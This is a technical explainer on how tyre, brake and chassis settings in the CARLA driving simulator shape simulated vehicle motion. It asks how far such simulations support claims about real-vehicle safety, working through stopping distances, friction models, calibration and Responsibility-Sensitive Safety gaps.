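# Vehicle physics in driving simulators: whether tyre, brake and chassis settings in CARLA support claims about real-vehicle safety

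## What a driving simulator calculates and what a safety claim needs from it

A driving simulator is a computer program that calculates how a vehicle moves through a virtual road scene. Developers connect driving software to it, let the software steer and brake the virtual vehicle, and check for collisions. Much testing of automated driving happens this way because simulated crashes hurt nobody and the same dangerous situation can be repeated many times. Many researchers use CARLA, an open-source simulator built on the Unreal game engine. In CARLA, the experimenter sets the numbers that determine tyre grip, brake strength and chassis behaviour, or accepts the defaults. A safety result from the simulator depends partly on those numbers, and anyone who wants to apply the result to a real car has to know how much it depends on them.

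### A simulated stop in front of a pedestrian

*Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tests a controller on a simulated Tesla Model 3 in CARLA. The car approaches a junction where a parked truck hides pedestrians, who step out at random times and walk at 1 m/s. The controller estimates the probability of getting through without a collision and slows the car early whenever that probability falls below a chosen threshold. Once a pedestrian comes into view, an emergency controller brakes. Starting 120 m away at 6 m/s, the car avoided a collision in 98% of 50 random trials, compared with 74% for a controller that only tracked a set speed. The paper concludes that the method "ensures long-term safety" and leaves real-world experiments to future work.

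The emergency brake command in these runs is 0.05, on a scale where 1 is full braking. A footnote mentions that small brake commands in CARLA can cause rapid deceleration. This matters because the car in this set-up can see a pedestrian only within 10 m of the crossing point, and stopping from 6 m/s in 10 m takes a deceleration of 1.8 m/s². If a real car reached 9 m/s² at full braking and responded in proportion to the command, 0.05 would produce only 0.45 m/s², and the car would need 40 m to stop. A real car would not necessarily crash, since the controller often slows the car beforehand and engineers would choose another command for a real vehicle. But the controller's probability estimates also came from simulated trials with the same brake, so an unrealistically strong brake would make both the controller's design and its test results too optimistic.

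Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a survey of 235 studies, divide a test set-up into six components. The pedestrian result needs something from each before it can reach a real car:

- Scenario: the real junction has similar sight lines, slope and road surface.
- Actors: real pedestrians step out and walk roughly as the simulated ones do.
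- Perception: the car notices them as early as in the experiment, where a simple rule about positions decided who was visible.
- Localization: the car knows its own position and speed about as exactly.
- Actuation: the same command produces about the same deceleration, after about the same delay.
- ECU/control: the car's own computer runs the software as promptly as the simulation did, with its step of 0.05 s.

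Brake and chassis settings are part of actuation. Grip is part of both actuation and the scenario, because it depends on the tyre and the road.

### The closed loop

In a closed-loop test, the driving software's commands move the vehicle and so change what the software senses next, which cannot happen when a developer plays it a recorded drive. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simulation-based Validation for Autonomous Driving Systems* that CARLA's server computes the physics and draws the scene, while client programs handle perception, planning and control.

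In one turn of the loop, the server calculates what the sensors would register and sends it to the client. The driving software detects a pedestrian ahead and sends a command to stop, which in CARLA's source code is little more than numbers for throttle, steering and brake. The simulated actuator converts the brake number into brake torque, a twisting force on each wheel. The torque slows the wheel relative to the road, which produces a backward force at the tyre. The server divides the total force by the car's mass to get a deceleration, then applies it over a short time step to get a new speed and position. It uses these to calculate the next sensor readings.

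Users can configure the timing of this exchange. By default, the server runs without waiting for the client, but in synchronous mode it waits for a signal before each step. CARLA's documentation page *Synchrony and time-step* warns against steps longer than 0.1 s because the physics then stops being representative.

An error in the physics affects the software's later commands. If the simulated car slows too sharply, the software responds to the lower speed by easing off the brake or accelerating. Wang and colleagues found that an abrupt response to small brake commands led to later pedal commands that compensated for it, and the car's speed oscillated.

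### Grip, slip and stopping distance

Apart from gravity and air resistance, the tyres supply every force that changes a car's motion. The friction coefficient, µ, is the largest horizontal force a tyre can produce divided by the vertical load on it. With a µ of 0.8 and a load of 4,000 newtons, a tyre can push the car sideways or backwards with a force of at most 3,200 newtons.

The load on each tyre changes as the car moves. *DynLimit* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a simulation benchmark for driving near the tyre limit, uses a 1,500 kg vehicle with its centre of mass 0.55 m above the road and 2.8 m between the axles. Braking at 8 m/s² shifts about 2,360 newtons of load from the rear axle to the front (mass × deceleration × centre-of-mass height ÷ axle spacing). This shift, about a sixth of the car's weight, increases the front tyres' grip and reduces the rear tyres' grip.

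A tyre produces these forces by slipping. Under braking, the wheel turns more slowly than it would if it rolled freely at the same road speed. In a corner, the wheel points slightly away from its direction of travel, and the angle between the two is the slip angle. Force grows almost in proportion to slip at first, peaks, and usually falls once the tyre slides. A locked wheel therefore tends to brake worse than one held just short of locking, and it hardly steers at all.

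Braking and cornering draw on a single grip budget. If F<sub>x</sub> is the braking force, F<sub>y</sub> the cornering force and F<sub>z</sub> the vertical load, then

√(F<sub>x</sub>² + F<sub>y</sub>²) ≤ µF<sub>z</sub>

The combined cornering and braking force on a tyre is limited to µF<sub>z</sub>, which forms a circle, called the friction circle, when the two forces are plotted against each other. Because the forces act at right angles, a tyre using 60% of the limit for cornering can still use 80% for braking, but if braking uses the full limit, no force is left for steering. The model in *DynLimit* calculates the two forces separately and, where their combination exceeds µF<sub>z</sub>, reduces both by the same factor.

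For a straight stop the calculation is short. A car at speed v travels for a delay τ before the brakes act, then slows at a constant deceleration a:

d = vτ + v²/(2a)

On a level road, without aerodynamic force, the tyres together carry the car's weight, mg. Their total horizontal force cannot exceed µmg, where µ is the friction coefficient, so the car's deceleration cannot exceed µg. At 50 km/h, with a 0.5 s delay before braking, a car that uses all of its grip stops in about 19 m when µ is 0.8 and 32 m when µ is 0.4. At 100 km/h the distances are 63 m and 112 m. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so an error in µ changes the result much more at high speed. *VehDyn* (2026), which couples the vehicle-dynamics program CarSim to CARLA, found the same pattern, with low friction lengthening braking distances at every speed and more so at higher speeds. Yaw (turning) and roll (leaning)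 showed no such simple ordering by friction, so a correct µ does much more to make a simulated straight stop accurate than to make the handling accurate.

The product µg is also an upper limit on deceleration. A car may not reach it if its brakes are too weak or if the deceleration takes time to build. In a CARLA test with a friction coefficient of 0.4, which allows 3.9 m/s², *OSC2Runner* (2026) reports a peak of 3.5 m/s².

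### Four claims of rising strength

How realistic the physics has to be depends on the claim being made. The weakest useful claim is that the code runs correctly, meaning that messages arrive, commands have the right sign, and an override triggers when it should. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) tests a "shield", software that overrides a driving program before it can reach an unsafe state. The shield assumes that a pedestrian can move 1 m in any direction every half second, and in the CARLA runs the car never violated the safety specification. This is decent evidence that the shield works as its designers intended. For this claim, the vehicle physics only needs to be plausible, although an unrealistically strong brake could hide a mistake in the shield's model of the car.

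A stronger claim is that method A beats method B in this simulator. Testing both methods on the same virtual car is not always enough to support this claim, because the winner can depend on the friction setting (µ). Xiao and colleagues deliberately left their vehicle model uncalibrated because both of their methods drove the same car, yet their ranking changed with µ. In a task that combines braking with steering around an obstacle, they compared Pure Pursuit, a simple path-following rule, with a planner that chooses among candidate paths. At a µ of 0.3, Pure Pursuit passed three of five difficulty levels and the planner passed none. At 0.6 and 0.9, the planner passed all five and Pure Pursuit passed four.

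Rankings can also depend on how well each method's internal model matches the simulator. Wang and colleagues attribute one rival method's collisions in some runs of the pedestrian experiment to its inaccurate model of the car's motion. In *PCARNN–DCBF*, Yu and Scheidegger (2025) report that their learned controller for keeping a vehicle inside a permitted area clearly outperformed analytical baselines in CARLA. They also point out that the bicycle model, which merges the two wheels of each axle into one, omits load transfer and the coupling between braking and cornering forces. Those effects grow in hard manoeuvres, so the margin over an analytical baseline probably depends on how hard the car is driven in the test and how CARLA's vehicle behaves under those conditions.

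Another claim is that a controller keeps a given car within a limit, such as stopping before the line or staying in its lane at 80 km/h on a wet road. This claim depends directly and heavily on vehicle physics. The values for grip, brakes, mass and delay must match that car on that road, or at least be wrong in a known direction, and only measurements on the car can establish that they do.

The claim that the car is safe on the road needs all of this, as well as evidence about how often dangerous situations occur, what other people do, and when sensors and components fail. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, argue that validating a simulator for this purpose is as hard as validating the driving software. Even if a simulator predicts one driving program's accident rate almost perfectly, a new program may, once in a hundred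 million cases, do something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The accurate prediction for the first program does not show that the simulator models this confusion. The argument is strong for human behaviour but weaker for tyres, which obey the same physics whichever program is driving and which engineers can measure across their whole range of load and slip. But if engineers have checked a tyre model only in gentle braking, that check does not cover a new program that brakes at the limit.

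*Simulation Credibility Assessment* (2025), a white paper from the industry association prostep ivip, defines a similar scale with four credibility levels. The lowest covers relative comparisons between designs and is "not applicable for product V&V" (verification and validation). The highest lets simulation replace physical tests and requires predictions over the full working range, with an uncertainty analysis. By that standard, the pedestrian experiment offers evidence for a comparison, but the claim "ensures long-term safety" would require a much higher credibility level.

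### Calibration, validation and transfer

Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters until its output fits chosen data. Validation means comparing the model, for a stated use, with physical measurements that were not used to adjust it. The European Union's approval rules for automated driving systems, published on EUR-Lex, make the same distinction and separate both from verification, which checks that the code implements the intended equations. The rules tie validation to the model's "intended uses", so a model can be valid only for particular uses.

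A simulator can match a real car's straight-line stop and still be wrong about how the car corners while braking. Suppose a test car stops from 50 km/h with a deceleration of 0.8 g, and an engineer adjusts the simulator until the simulated stop matches. At least two settings would produce this match. In one, µ is 0.8 and the brakes use all of the grip. In the other, µ is 1.0 and the brakes limit the deceleration to 0.8 g. By the friction circle, the second car can still corner at 0.6 g during the stop, while the first has no grip left for cornering. The engineer could find out which setting is closer to the test car with a validation test that combines braking and steering, but not from straight stops alone.

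A simulated safety result transfers if it agrees with the result of the matching physical test. A validated vehicle model makes transfer more likely but does not guarantee it, because perception, timing or pedestrian behaviour may still differ. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that only 61 of their 235 studies reported measurements from more than one of four categories: sensor correspondence, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. There is therefore little evidence linking errors in the physics to changed safety verdicts.

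### False confidence and false alarms

A simulator that is more forgiving than reality creates false confidence because its tests don't expose some of the real system's failures. For example, a simulated car that stops from 10 m/s in 3.5 m must decelerate at more than 14 m/s². This requires a friction coefficient (µ) of at least 1.45, far more than an ordinary tyre has on an ordinary road. Any safety distance tested with such brakes looks more generous than it is.

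Engineers may spend weeks on false alarms, which are failures that exist only in the simulation, or retune a controller to suit the simulated car rather than the real one. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), which repeated simulated tests on a track, reported both false alarms and missed failures. Of eight track runs of scenarios that had failed in simulation, five were unsafe and three were not. In a scenario that had been safe in simulation, with a smallest distance of 5.85 m, the real car came within 1.94 m.

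The same wrong setting can hide a real failure and create a false one. If a simulated car's brakes are too strong, it can stop short of a pedestrian the real car would hit, and a vehicle following close behind may hit it in a collision that would not happen on the road. Making the brakes weaker than the real car's as a precaution avoids hiding the pedestrian collision, but it gives the following driver more time than a real one would have, so the test can miss real rear-end collisions.

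## How CARLA turns tyre, brake and chassis settings into motion

CARLA has two release lines, which calculate vehicle motion with different physics engines (the software that works out forces and collisions). The older line, numbered 0.9, runs on Unreal Engine 4.26 and uses NVIDIA's PhysX. *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (MattRoweEAIF, 2025) announced a new version in this line in September 2025. The newer line began with version 0.10.0, which moved to Unreal Engine 5.5 and replaced PhysX with Chaos, Epic Games' own physics engine for Unreal, according to CARLA's changelog, *LATEST Changes*. CARLA's current documentation covers version 1.0, which runs on Unreal Engine 5.8.

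Both lines remain in use because some users rely on functions and assets that the developers have not yet moved to the new engine, according to CARLA's *release 0.10.0* (2024). A paper that names only "CARLA" therefore does not identify its tyre model. The version number also matters within the older line. CARLA's *release 0.9.10* (2020) changed the centre of mass, suspension and wheel friction of its vehicles, and corkyw10 (2021), in *CARLA 0.9.12 Release*, announced further changes to wheel physics. Two experiments that used default settings may therefore have simulated different vehicle behaviour if they ran on different versions.

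### The settings and their defaults

A Python script reads a car's settings with `get_physics_control`, edits them, and applies them with `apply_physics_control`. The changes last until the run ends. The table gives the defaults from CARLA's source code for the 0.9 line and from its current source code for the newer line.

| Setting | 0.9 line (PhysX) | Newer line (Chaos) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
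| Tyre grip (multiplier) | `tire_friction`, 3.5 | `friction_force_multiplier`, 3.0 | Scales the largest force the tyre can produce |
| Brake torque (Nm per wheel) | 1,500 | 1,500 | Braking force at full command, if the tyre can hold it |
| Handbrake torque (Nm per wheel) | 3,000 | 3,000 | The same, for the handbrake |
| Sideways stiffness | `lat_stiff_value`, 17 | `cornering_stiffness`, 1,000 | How fast cornering force grows with slip angle |
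| Lengthwise stiffness | `long_stiff_value`, 1,000 | none | How fast braking force grows with slip |
| Wheel damping (kg·m²/s) | 1.0 | none | Slows a freely turning wheel |
| Wheel radius (cm) | set for each vehicle | 30 | Converts torque into force |
| Largest steering angle (degrees) | 70 | 70 | Wheel angle at full steering command |
| Anti-lock braking | none | off | Keeps a braked wheel from locking |

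These are values for a generic wheel. Each car model, such as the Tesla Model 3, can have its own values in its asset file, so an experimenter has to read them from the spawned car and report them with the CARLA version. The generic values do not look like measurements, because *Add wheeled vehicle tire options*, a code change in Flax Engine, another game engine that uses PhysX, has the same sideways stiffness of 17.

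The source code is not always consistent about defaults or units. In the 0.9 line, CARLA's client library sets the default wheel damping to 0.25, a quarter of the value in the server code. For an 1,800 kg car with 0.33 m wheels coasting at 100 km/h, wheel damping would cause a deceleration of about 0.14 m/s² with the client value and 0.57 m/s² with the server value. The newer line has a default spring rate of 250, which CARLA's reference page labels as newtons per metre. A spring that soft would sag almost 18 m under a quarter of the same car's weight. The value makes sense in newtons per centimetre, which would put it close to the spring rate of a real car.

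Mass and centre of mass are set for the whole vehicle. Mass, in kilograms, affects straight-line braking only when the brakes, rather than the tyres, limit the braking force. The centre of mass is a position vector, and raising it shifts more load between the wheels. In the newer line, CARLA's vehicle code treats this vector as an absolute position on some cars and as an offset from the calculated centre on others.

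The drag coefficient, which has no unit, hardly affects a hard stop, because air resistance slows a typical car by less than 0.2 m/s² at 100 km/h. Unreal Engine's *class unreal.ChaosWheeledVehicleMovementComponent(outer=None, name='None')* defines the chassis width and height that Chaos uses for drag. Villanueva Domingo (2025), in *Vehicle Dynamics Modeling*, puts a passenger car's frontal area at about 80% of width times height, so using the full product overstates the drag by about a quarter.

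The torque curve gives engine torque in newton-metres at each engine speed, which affects acceleration rather than braking. The steering curve can reduce the maximum steering angle as speed rises. If its value is 1 at every speed, as in CARLA's documentation example, the car can turn its wheels as far at 100 km/h as at parking speed.

In the 0.9 releases, an experimenter can also place a friction trigger, an invisible box on the map. When a car enters the box, CARLA overwrites the friction value of all its wheels, so the box can represent an icy stretch of road but not a road with ice on only one side.

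### One time step

Suppose a 1,800 kg car is travelling at 50 km/h on a level road with a friction coefficient (µ) of 0.9. Its wheels have a radius of 0.33 m, and the brakes apply 1,000 Nm of torque to each. PhysX treats the car as masses on springs, one for each wheel, according to NVIDIA's vehicle documentation.

The physics engine first finds the road below each wheel, usually by tracing a straight line downward. The distance to the road determines how far the spring is compressed, and the spring and damper forces give the load on the tyre. Without load transfer, each tyre would carry 4,415 newtons.

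The engine then calculates slip. A wheel that rolls freely at this speed turns at 42 radians per second. If it turns at 38, its outer edge moves about 10% more slowly than the road beneath it, so its slip is about 0.1. For cornering, the engine calculates the slip angle.

Slip then determines force. NVIDIA's documentation of a later PhysX version approximates the lengthwise force as stiffness times slip. PhysX multiplies CARLA's `long_stiff_value` by gravity, so the default of 1,000 becomes about 9,800 newtons per unit of slip. PhysX's source code also rounds the force off as it approaches the grip limit. For pure braking, with stiffness C, slip s and load F<sub>z</sub>, the formula amounts to

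F = µF<sub>z</sub> [1 − (1 − Cs / (3µF<sub>z</sub>))³]

until Cs reaches 3µF<sub>z</sub>. Beyond that point the force stays at µF<sub>z</sub>.

The brake torque slows the wheel, while the tyre force acts to keep it turning. The two balance when the tyre force equals 1,000 Nm ÷ 0.33 m, or 3,030 newtons. The formula gives that force at a slip of 0.46, where the wheel turns at about half its free-rolling speed, whereas a real tyre would need a slip of around 0.05.

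Finally, the engine adds up the forces on the body. Four tyres at 3,030 newtons each give 12,120 newtons, and dividing by the mass gives a deceleration of 6.7 m/s², so the car loses 0.067 m/s over 0.01 s. The engine uses the new speed to update the car's position, then starts again with the springs, which the braking has compressed further at the front.

### Why the examples use a tyre friction of 2 to 4.5

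Ordinary tyres on dry asphalt have a friction coefficient (µ) of about 0.8 to 1.0. CARLA's *Control and monitor vehicle physics* sets `tire_friction` to 2.0 at the front and 3.0 at the rear. An older version of the same example, CARLA's *How to control vehicle physics*, gives the four wheels values of 4.5, 2.5, 1.0 and 1.5 and four different radii, from 15 to 30 cm, then applies these settings to a randomly chosen vehicle. No real car is set up this way, so the example is useful for learning the syntax, but its numbers are unsuitable for experiments.

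The high values also reflect the fact that, in Unreal, `tire_friction` is only one factor in the friction between tyre and road. PhysX looks up a friction value for each combination of road surface and tyre type (NVIDIA's reference, older version). According to monoDrive's *PhysX Vehicles*, the manual of another simulator built on Unreal and PhysX, the engine multiplies the tyre's number by the friction of the road material. Unreal's standard material has a friction of 0.7. On such a road, a `tire_friction` of 3.5 would give a µ of 2.45, and a µ of 0.9 would need a setting of about 1.3.

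Game developers may also raise grip to make cars easier to drive. In the NVIDIA forum thread *Stable Vehicle*, a developer whose car kept spinning after small steering movements raised the friction to as much as 1.5. This is reasonable for a game, but in a safety test it removes a failure that the test may be meant to detect.

Even after allowing for the road material, a very high friction setting produces less deceleration than its value suggests. With the default lengthwise stiffness, a fully locked tyre with a µ of 3.5 and a load of 4,415 newtons produces about 7,900 newtons of braking force, as if its µ were 1.8, because the stiffness limits the force before the grip does. But the default sideways stiffness is high enough to use much more of the grip in cornering. A car with 1.6 m between its left and right wheels and a centre of mass 0.55 m high tips over at about 1.45 g, so with this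 much grip it could roll over in a bend where a real car would slide.

### Whether the brakes or the tyres set the limit

The braking force at one wheel is roughly brake torque divided by wheel radius or µ times the load on that wheel, whichever is smaller. For the whole 1,800 kg car at a µ of 0.9, the tyres can supply 0.9 × 1,800 × 9.81, or about 15,900 newtons. With 0.33 m wheels, the brakes reach this limit at a total torque of 5,240 Nm. More torque locks the wheels but does not shorten the stop.

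The generic CARLA brakes supply 4 × 1,500 = 6,000 Nm, enough to slow the car at 10.1 m/s² if the tyres hold. They hold at a `tire_friction` of 3.5, so the car stops at about 1 g, like a good car on a dry road. The stop looks realistic although the grip is far too high. The error is also hard to detect by varying the grip. If the road material's friction is 1 and the car has the centre-of-mass height and axle spacing of the vehicle in *DynLimit*, every `tire_friction` above about 1.8 produces the same straight stop.

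At realistic grip, the distribution of brake torque matters as well as the total. Braking at 8.8 m/s² moves about 3,100 newtons of load from the rear axle to the front. If the car's weight is evenly distributed at rest, each front tyre could then use 1,775 Nm of brake torque and each rear tyre only 850 Nm. With 1,500 Nm on every wheel, the rear wheels lock while the front tyres still have unused grip. The car slows at 8.0 m/s² instead of 8.8 and takes 12.0 m rather than 10.9 m to stop from 50 km/h, even though its total torque is above 5,240 Nm. On a real road, locked rear wheels would also make the car likely to spin.

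In the pedestrian experiment by Wang and colleagues, a brake command of 0.05 had to produce a deceleration of at least 1.8 m/s². Villanueva Domingo writes braking force as command times torque divided by radius. By that rule, the generic brake would slow an 1,800 kg car at only 0.5 m/s². The Tesla model in the experiment must have had a much stronger brake, or something else, such as engine braking, must have slowed it.

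### What changes under Chaos

Tyre settings written for PhysX cannot be reused unchanged in the newer line. Brake torque keeps its unit and roughly its meaning. The grip number is still a multiplier, but it has a new name and a different default. Sideways stiffness goes from 17 to 1,000 on a different scale, and lengthwise stiffness has no counterpart. Chaos appears to use a simpler braking rule, which divides torque by radius to get the force and caps that force at the available grip.

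Chaos also handles wheel load differently, through a `wheel_load_ratio` that runs from 0, where a tyre's grip ignores the load on it, to 1, where grip follows the load. CARLA's reference page describes the upper end as more realistic and the lower end as easier to handle in extreme manoeuvres. In the stop just described, each rear wheel carries about 3,000 newtons, down from 4,415 at rest. If the default ratio of 0.5 means that Chaos averages these two loads, it gives each rear wheel about 24% too much grip.

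An experimenter cannot correct this from Python. The function behind `apply_physics_control` in CARLA's vehicle code passes on wheel radius, grip, steering angle, brake torques and the switches for anti-lock braking and traction control, but not cornering stiffness, the curve of sideways force against slip, the suspension values or the load ratio. If a script sets `cornering_stiffness` to a measured value, CARLA raises no error and the car still drives with the old value. An experimenter can detect this by calling `get_physics_control`, which returns the values the simulated wheel holds. A developer has to edit the vehicle in the Unreal editor to change the settings that the function does not pass on.

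Timing can cause a similar failure. Chaos creates the wheels only after the frame in which the car appears. If a script applies its settings before then, the wheel-setting function writes a warning to the log and skips the wheels.

Checking the result is harder than under PhysX because telemetry in CARLA's newer line includes slip and speed for each wheel but no tyre loads or forces. Chaos has fields for those forces but never fills them in, so CARLA's programmers left them out of the telemetry rather than report zeros.

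The choice of control interface can make the tyre and brake settings irrelevant. In November 2026 TIER IV (2026), the company behind the open-source driving software Autoware, announced its contribution to built-in Autoware support in CARLA 1.0. According to a comment in CARLA's code, Autoware's commands go through "acceleration control", which sets the car's forward speed directly and leaves the gearbox in neutral. Neither brake torque nor µ should limit deceleration on this path, so a team could set the grip for an icy road, request a deceleration of 8 m/s², and probably get it.

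Chaos has changed between versions. Unreal Engine (2022) recorded a bug in version 5.0.2 that applied tyre forces at the wheel's rest position instead of at the road. Even when testers lowered the wheels until the car drove "on stilts", it did not tip over. For a centre of mass 0.55 m above the road, applying the force one wheel radius too high removes about 60% of the load transfer. Epic fixed the bug in version 5.1, and users in the forum thread *Legacy wheel friction position* quote release notes that warn of dramatic changes in handling. Epic also added a switch that keeps the old behaviour and turned it on automatically for existing vehicles. CARLA's newer line started on a later Unreal version, but anyone who imports an older Chaos vehicle should check the switch.

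### The Magic Formula and load sensitivity

Vehicle engineers usually describe tyres with the Magic Formula, an equation that Hans Pacejka and colleagues developed to fit measurements from tyre test rigs. In its basic form, the force at slip s is

F = F<sub>z</sub> D sin(C arctan(Bs − E(Bs − arctan(Bs))))

D is the peak friction coefficient, and B, C and E set the steepness and shape of the curve (this C is not the stiffness in the PhysX formula). Engineers use the equation because it follows the measured rise, peak and decline with only a few numbers, but it does not explain how rubber grips a road.

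With Magic Formula coefficients commonly used for dry asphalt (B = 10, C = 1.9, E = 0.97), tyre force peaks at a slip of 0.18, and a locked wheel produces 91% of the peak. With CARLA's generic stiffness, the PhysX tyre's force is still rising at a slip of 0.9 and does not fall when the wheel locks. Driving software that locks the wheels would therefore stop as quickly in CARLA as software that avoids locking. PhysX allows a three-point curve of friction against slip, which could represent the drop in force after the peak, but the wheel settings in CARLA 0.9.x do not include it.

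An experimenter can match the PhysX tyre's initial steepness to that of this Magic Formula tyre, at a µ of 0.9, by setting `long_stiff_value` to about 7,700. The PhysX tyre then reaches full grip at a slip of 0.16, but its grip still does not decline at higher slip.

Real tyres also show load sensitivity, which means that doubling the load on a tyre less than doubles the largest force it can produce. Suppose µ falls steadily from 1.00 at 2,000 newtons of load to 0.85 at 6,000. Two tyres that share 8,000 newtons equally can then produce 7,400 newtons of force. If cornering shifts the loads to 2,000 and 6,000, they can produce only 7,100. The end of the car with the larger load shift loses more grip, so engineers use anti-roll bars and springs to adjust whether the car tends to run wide or spin. BeamNG, the developer of a driving game, considers load sensitivity vital for simulating how weight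 transfer affects handling.

PhysX reproduces only part of this effect. According to NVIDIA, sideways stiffness rises with load and then levels off. CARLA's default `lat_stiff_max_load` of 2 sets the levelling-off point at twice the resting load. But the peak force is always a constant µ times the load, so the axle in the example would have the same total grip however the load was distributed. The settings also allow combinations that no real tyre has. Villanueva Domingo points out that µ and cornering stiffness are correlated in reality, so a model that takes them as separate inputs can be given inconsistent values. For example, lowering `tire_friction` to represent a wet road leaves the stiffness at its dry value.

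### What a production car has that CARLA leaves out

A production car has anti-lock braking, which releases and reapplies the brakes several times a second to keep each wheel near its peak braking force. CARLA's 0.9 line has no setting for it. The newer line has a switch that is off by default, but no settings for the thresholds or timings that engineers tune on a real system.

Brake pressure in a real car often takes a few tenths of a second to build. Unreal has a related setting, `brake_input_rate`, which limits how quickly the brake input can rise, but CARLA's Python settings do not include it. At 50 km/h a car travels 1.4 m in a tenth of a second, so this omission can affect the stopping distance more than a moderate error in µ does. An experimenter who needs the delay can add it to the commands before they reach CARLA.

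Neither line has a setting for tyre temperature, wear or inflation pressure. The engineering software company MathWorks offers a tyre model that takes inflation pressure and camber, the sideways tilt of the wheel, as inputs. On a real car, the suspension arms change camber and steering angle slightly as the body leans, but in CARLA's newer line the wheel moves along a straight axis, with a spring, a damper and an anti-roll value. The 0.9 line's wheel settings include no suspension values. These omissions matter little in a short straight stop from town speed, but they matter in long or repeated braking and in cornering near the limit of grip, where some researchers replace CARLA's vehicle model with a more detailed one.

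### Time steps and substeps

The physics engine holds forces constant during each time step, so longer steps bring larger errors. If an engine updates the speed first and then moves the car at the new speed, every stopping distance is too short by half the initial speed times the step length. From 50 km/h, the error is 0.35 m with steps of 0.05 s and 0.07 m with steps of 0.01 s.

CARLA can divide each step into substeps for the physics alone. According to its page *Synchrony and time-step*, the default is at most ten substeps of up to 0.01 s, so the page warns against steps longer than 0.1 s. An experiment with steps of 0.05 s therefore gets five physics updates per step, but the driving software still receives sensor data and changes its commands only once per step. If a pedestrian appears just after a sensor reading, the software can't detect them until the next reading, up to 0.05 s later.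 In that time, a car at 50 km/h travels up to 0.7 m.

Wheels need shorter time steps than the car body because they are light and the tyre force on them changes quickly with slip. With the generic stiffness, a simple step-by-step calculation for a 20 kg wheel becomes unstable at 10 m/s if the substeps exceed about 0.02 s. With the more realistic stiffness of 7,700, the limit falls below 0.003 s and shrinks further as the car slows. Game engines probably use soft tyres partly because this makes it easier to run in real time. An experimenter who raises the stiffness should also shorten the substeps, then halve them again and check that the stopping distance stays the same.

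Since version 0.9.12, CARLA's physics has been deterministic in synchronous mode, so the same commands from the same starting point produce the same motion. This makes failures easy to reproduce, but repeating a run fifty times provides no more evidence about the car than running it once, unless the experimenter varies something between runs.

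## Choosing values and matching them to a safety argument's assumptions

The right value for each CARLA setting depends on the purpose of the test. Some tests imitate a particular car, some repeat an earlier experiment, and others check a mathematical safety argument. Such an argument assumes certain facts about the car, usually that it can brake at some minimum rate.

### Where the numbers come from

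The simplest choice is to keep CARLA's defaults. Anyone with the same CARLA version can then repeat the run, and the defaults are good enough to show that code works. However, they do not support claims about a real car, because they are generic values that do not describe one.

Engineering software comes with generic values too. OptimumDynamics' *Starting Parameters*, a help page for a vehicle-dynamics program, suggests a friction coefficient (µ) of 1.1 for a passenger tyre and 0.5 in the wet, for use only when users have no data for their vehicle. The page's passenger car has a mass of 2,500 kg and a centre of mass 1 m above the road. If its axles are 2.8 m apart, braking at 8 m/s² shifts 29% of its weight to the front wheels, compared with about a sixth for the lower car in *DynLimit*. A generic value can therefore nearly double the weight transfer in hard braking.

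Many experimenters take their values from another project, often as a file of settings. CARLA's vehicles differ in these settings, as the GitHub page *Carla Utility Vehicles Physics Control JSON* notes for lengthwise tyre stiffness, so copying a vehicle's whole set of values is safer than moving single numbers from one car to another. Reusing values makes two projects' results comparable, but it doesn't make the values more accurate.

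Manufacturers can supply mass, dimensions and wheel radius, and sometimes test-rig data for the tyres and suspension. CarSim, the vehicle-dynamics program that *VehDyn* couples to CARLA, describes a car by such measurable properties, and many of its tables accept rig data directly. CARLA has fields for mass and wheel radius but no table for a measured tyre curve. Manufacturers cannot supply µ for a road they have not tested, and their data can justify a claim about a car only in the condition the data describe. For example, if an 1,800 kg car takes on 400 kg of passengers and luggage, and its brakes rather than its tyres limit the stop, its deceleration falls by 18%.

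Fitting the settings to measurements of the actual car gives the strongest support, within the range of speeds and manoeuvres that the measurements cover. Yu and Scheidegger, whose controller keeps a vehicle inside a permitted area, instead fit their bicycle model to recordings of simulated cars in CARLA. They start from known mass and geometry, adjust the tyre parameters until the predicted accelerations match the recorded ones, and check the result on held-out recordings. The procedure is careful, but it fits one model to another rather than to a real car.

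The remaining method is to tune the simulated car until it meets an analytical assumption, such as a guaranteed deceleration of 4 m/s². What this tuning can justify depends on how the safety argument uses the assumed value.

### The following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of mathematical driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. One of the rules fixes how far a car must stay behind the car in front. It assumes a bad case: the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car accelerates for the whole of its response time and only then brakes, at a rate it can guarantee. The smallest safe gap is

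d = v<sub>r</sub>ρ + ½aρ² + (v<sub>r</sub> + aρ)²/(2b<sub>r</sub>) − v<sub>f</sub>²/(2b<sub>f</sub>)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Here v<sub>r</sub> and v<sub>f</sub> are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time and a is the rear car's greatest acceleration. The rear car's guaranteed braking is b<sub>r</sub>, and the front car's hardest braking is b<sub>f</sub>.

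Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s. The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 s, then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s before it brakes, then needs another 55.1 m to stop. The front car stops in 25 m, so the gap must be at least 40.4 m.

| Response time (s) | Rear braking (m/s²) | Front braking (m/s²) | Smallest safe gap (m) |
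|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 8 | 40.4 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 8 | 34.1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 8 | 58.8 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 33.8 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 17.1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | no limit | 65.4 |

If the rear car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs a gap of 58.8 m. A driving program that still assumes 4 m/s² and keeps the 40.4 m gap would hit the stopped front car at 10.5 m/s, or 38 km/h.

If neither car can brake harder than 3 m/s², for instance on a slippery road with µ of about 0.3, the required gap shrinks to 17.1 m because the front car takes much longer to stop. It would be rash to rely on this, because if the front car has better tyres and can brake at 4 m/s², the required gap nearly doubles to 33.8 m.

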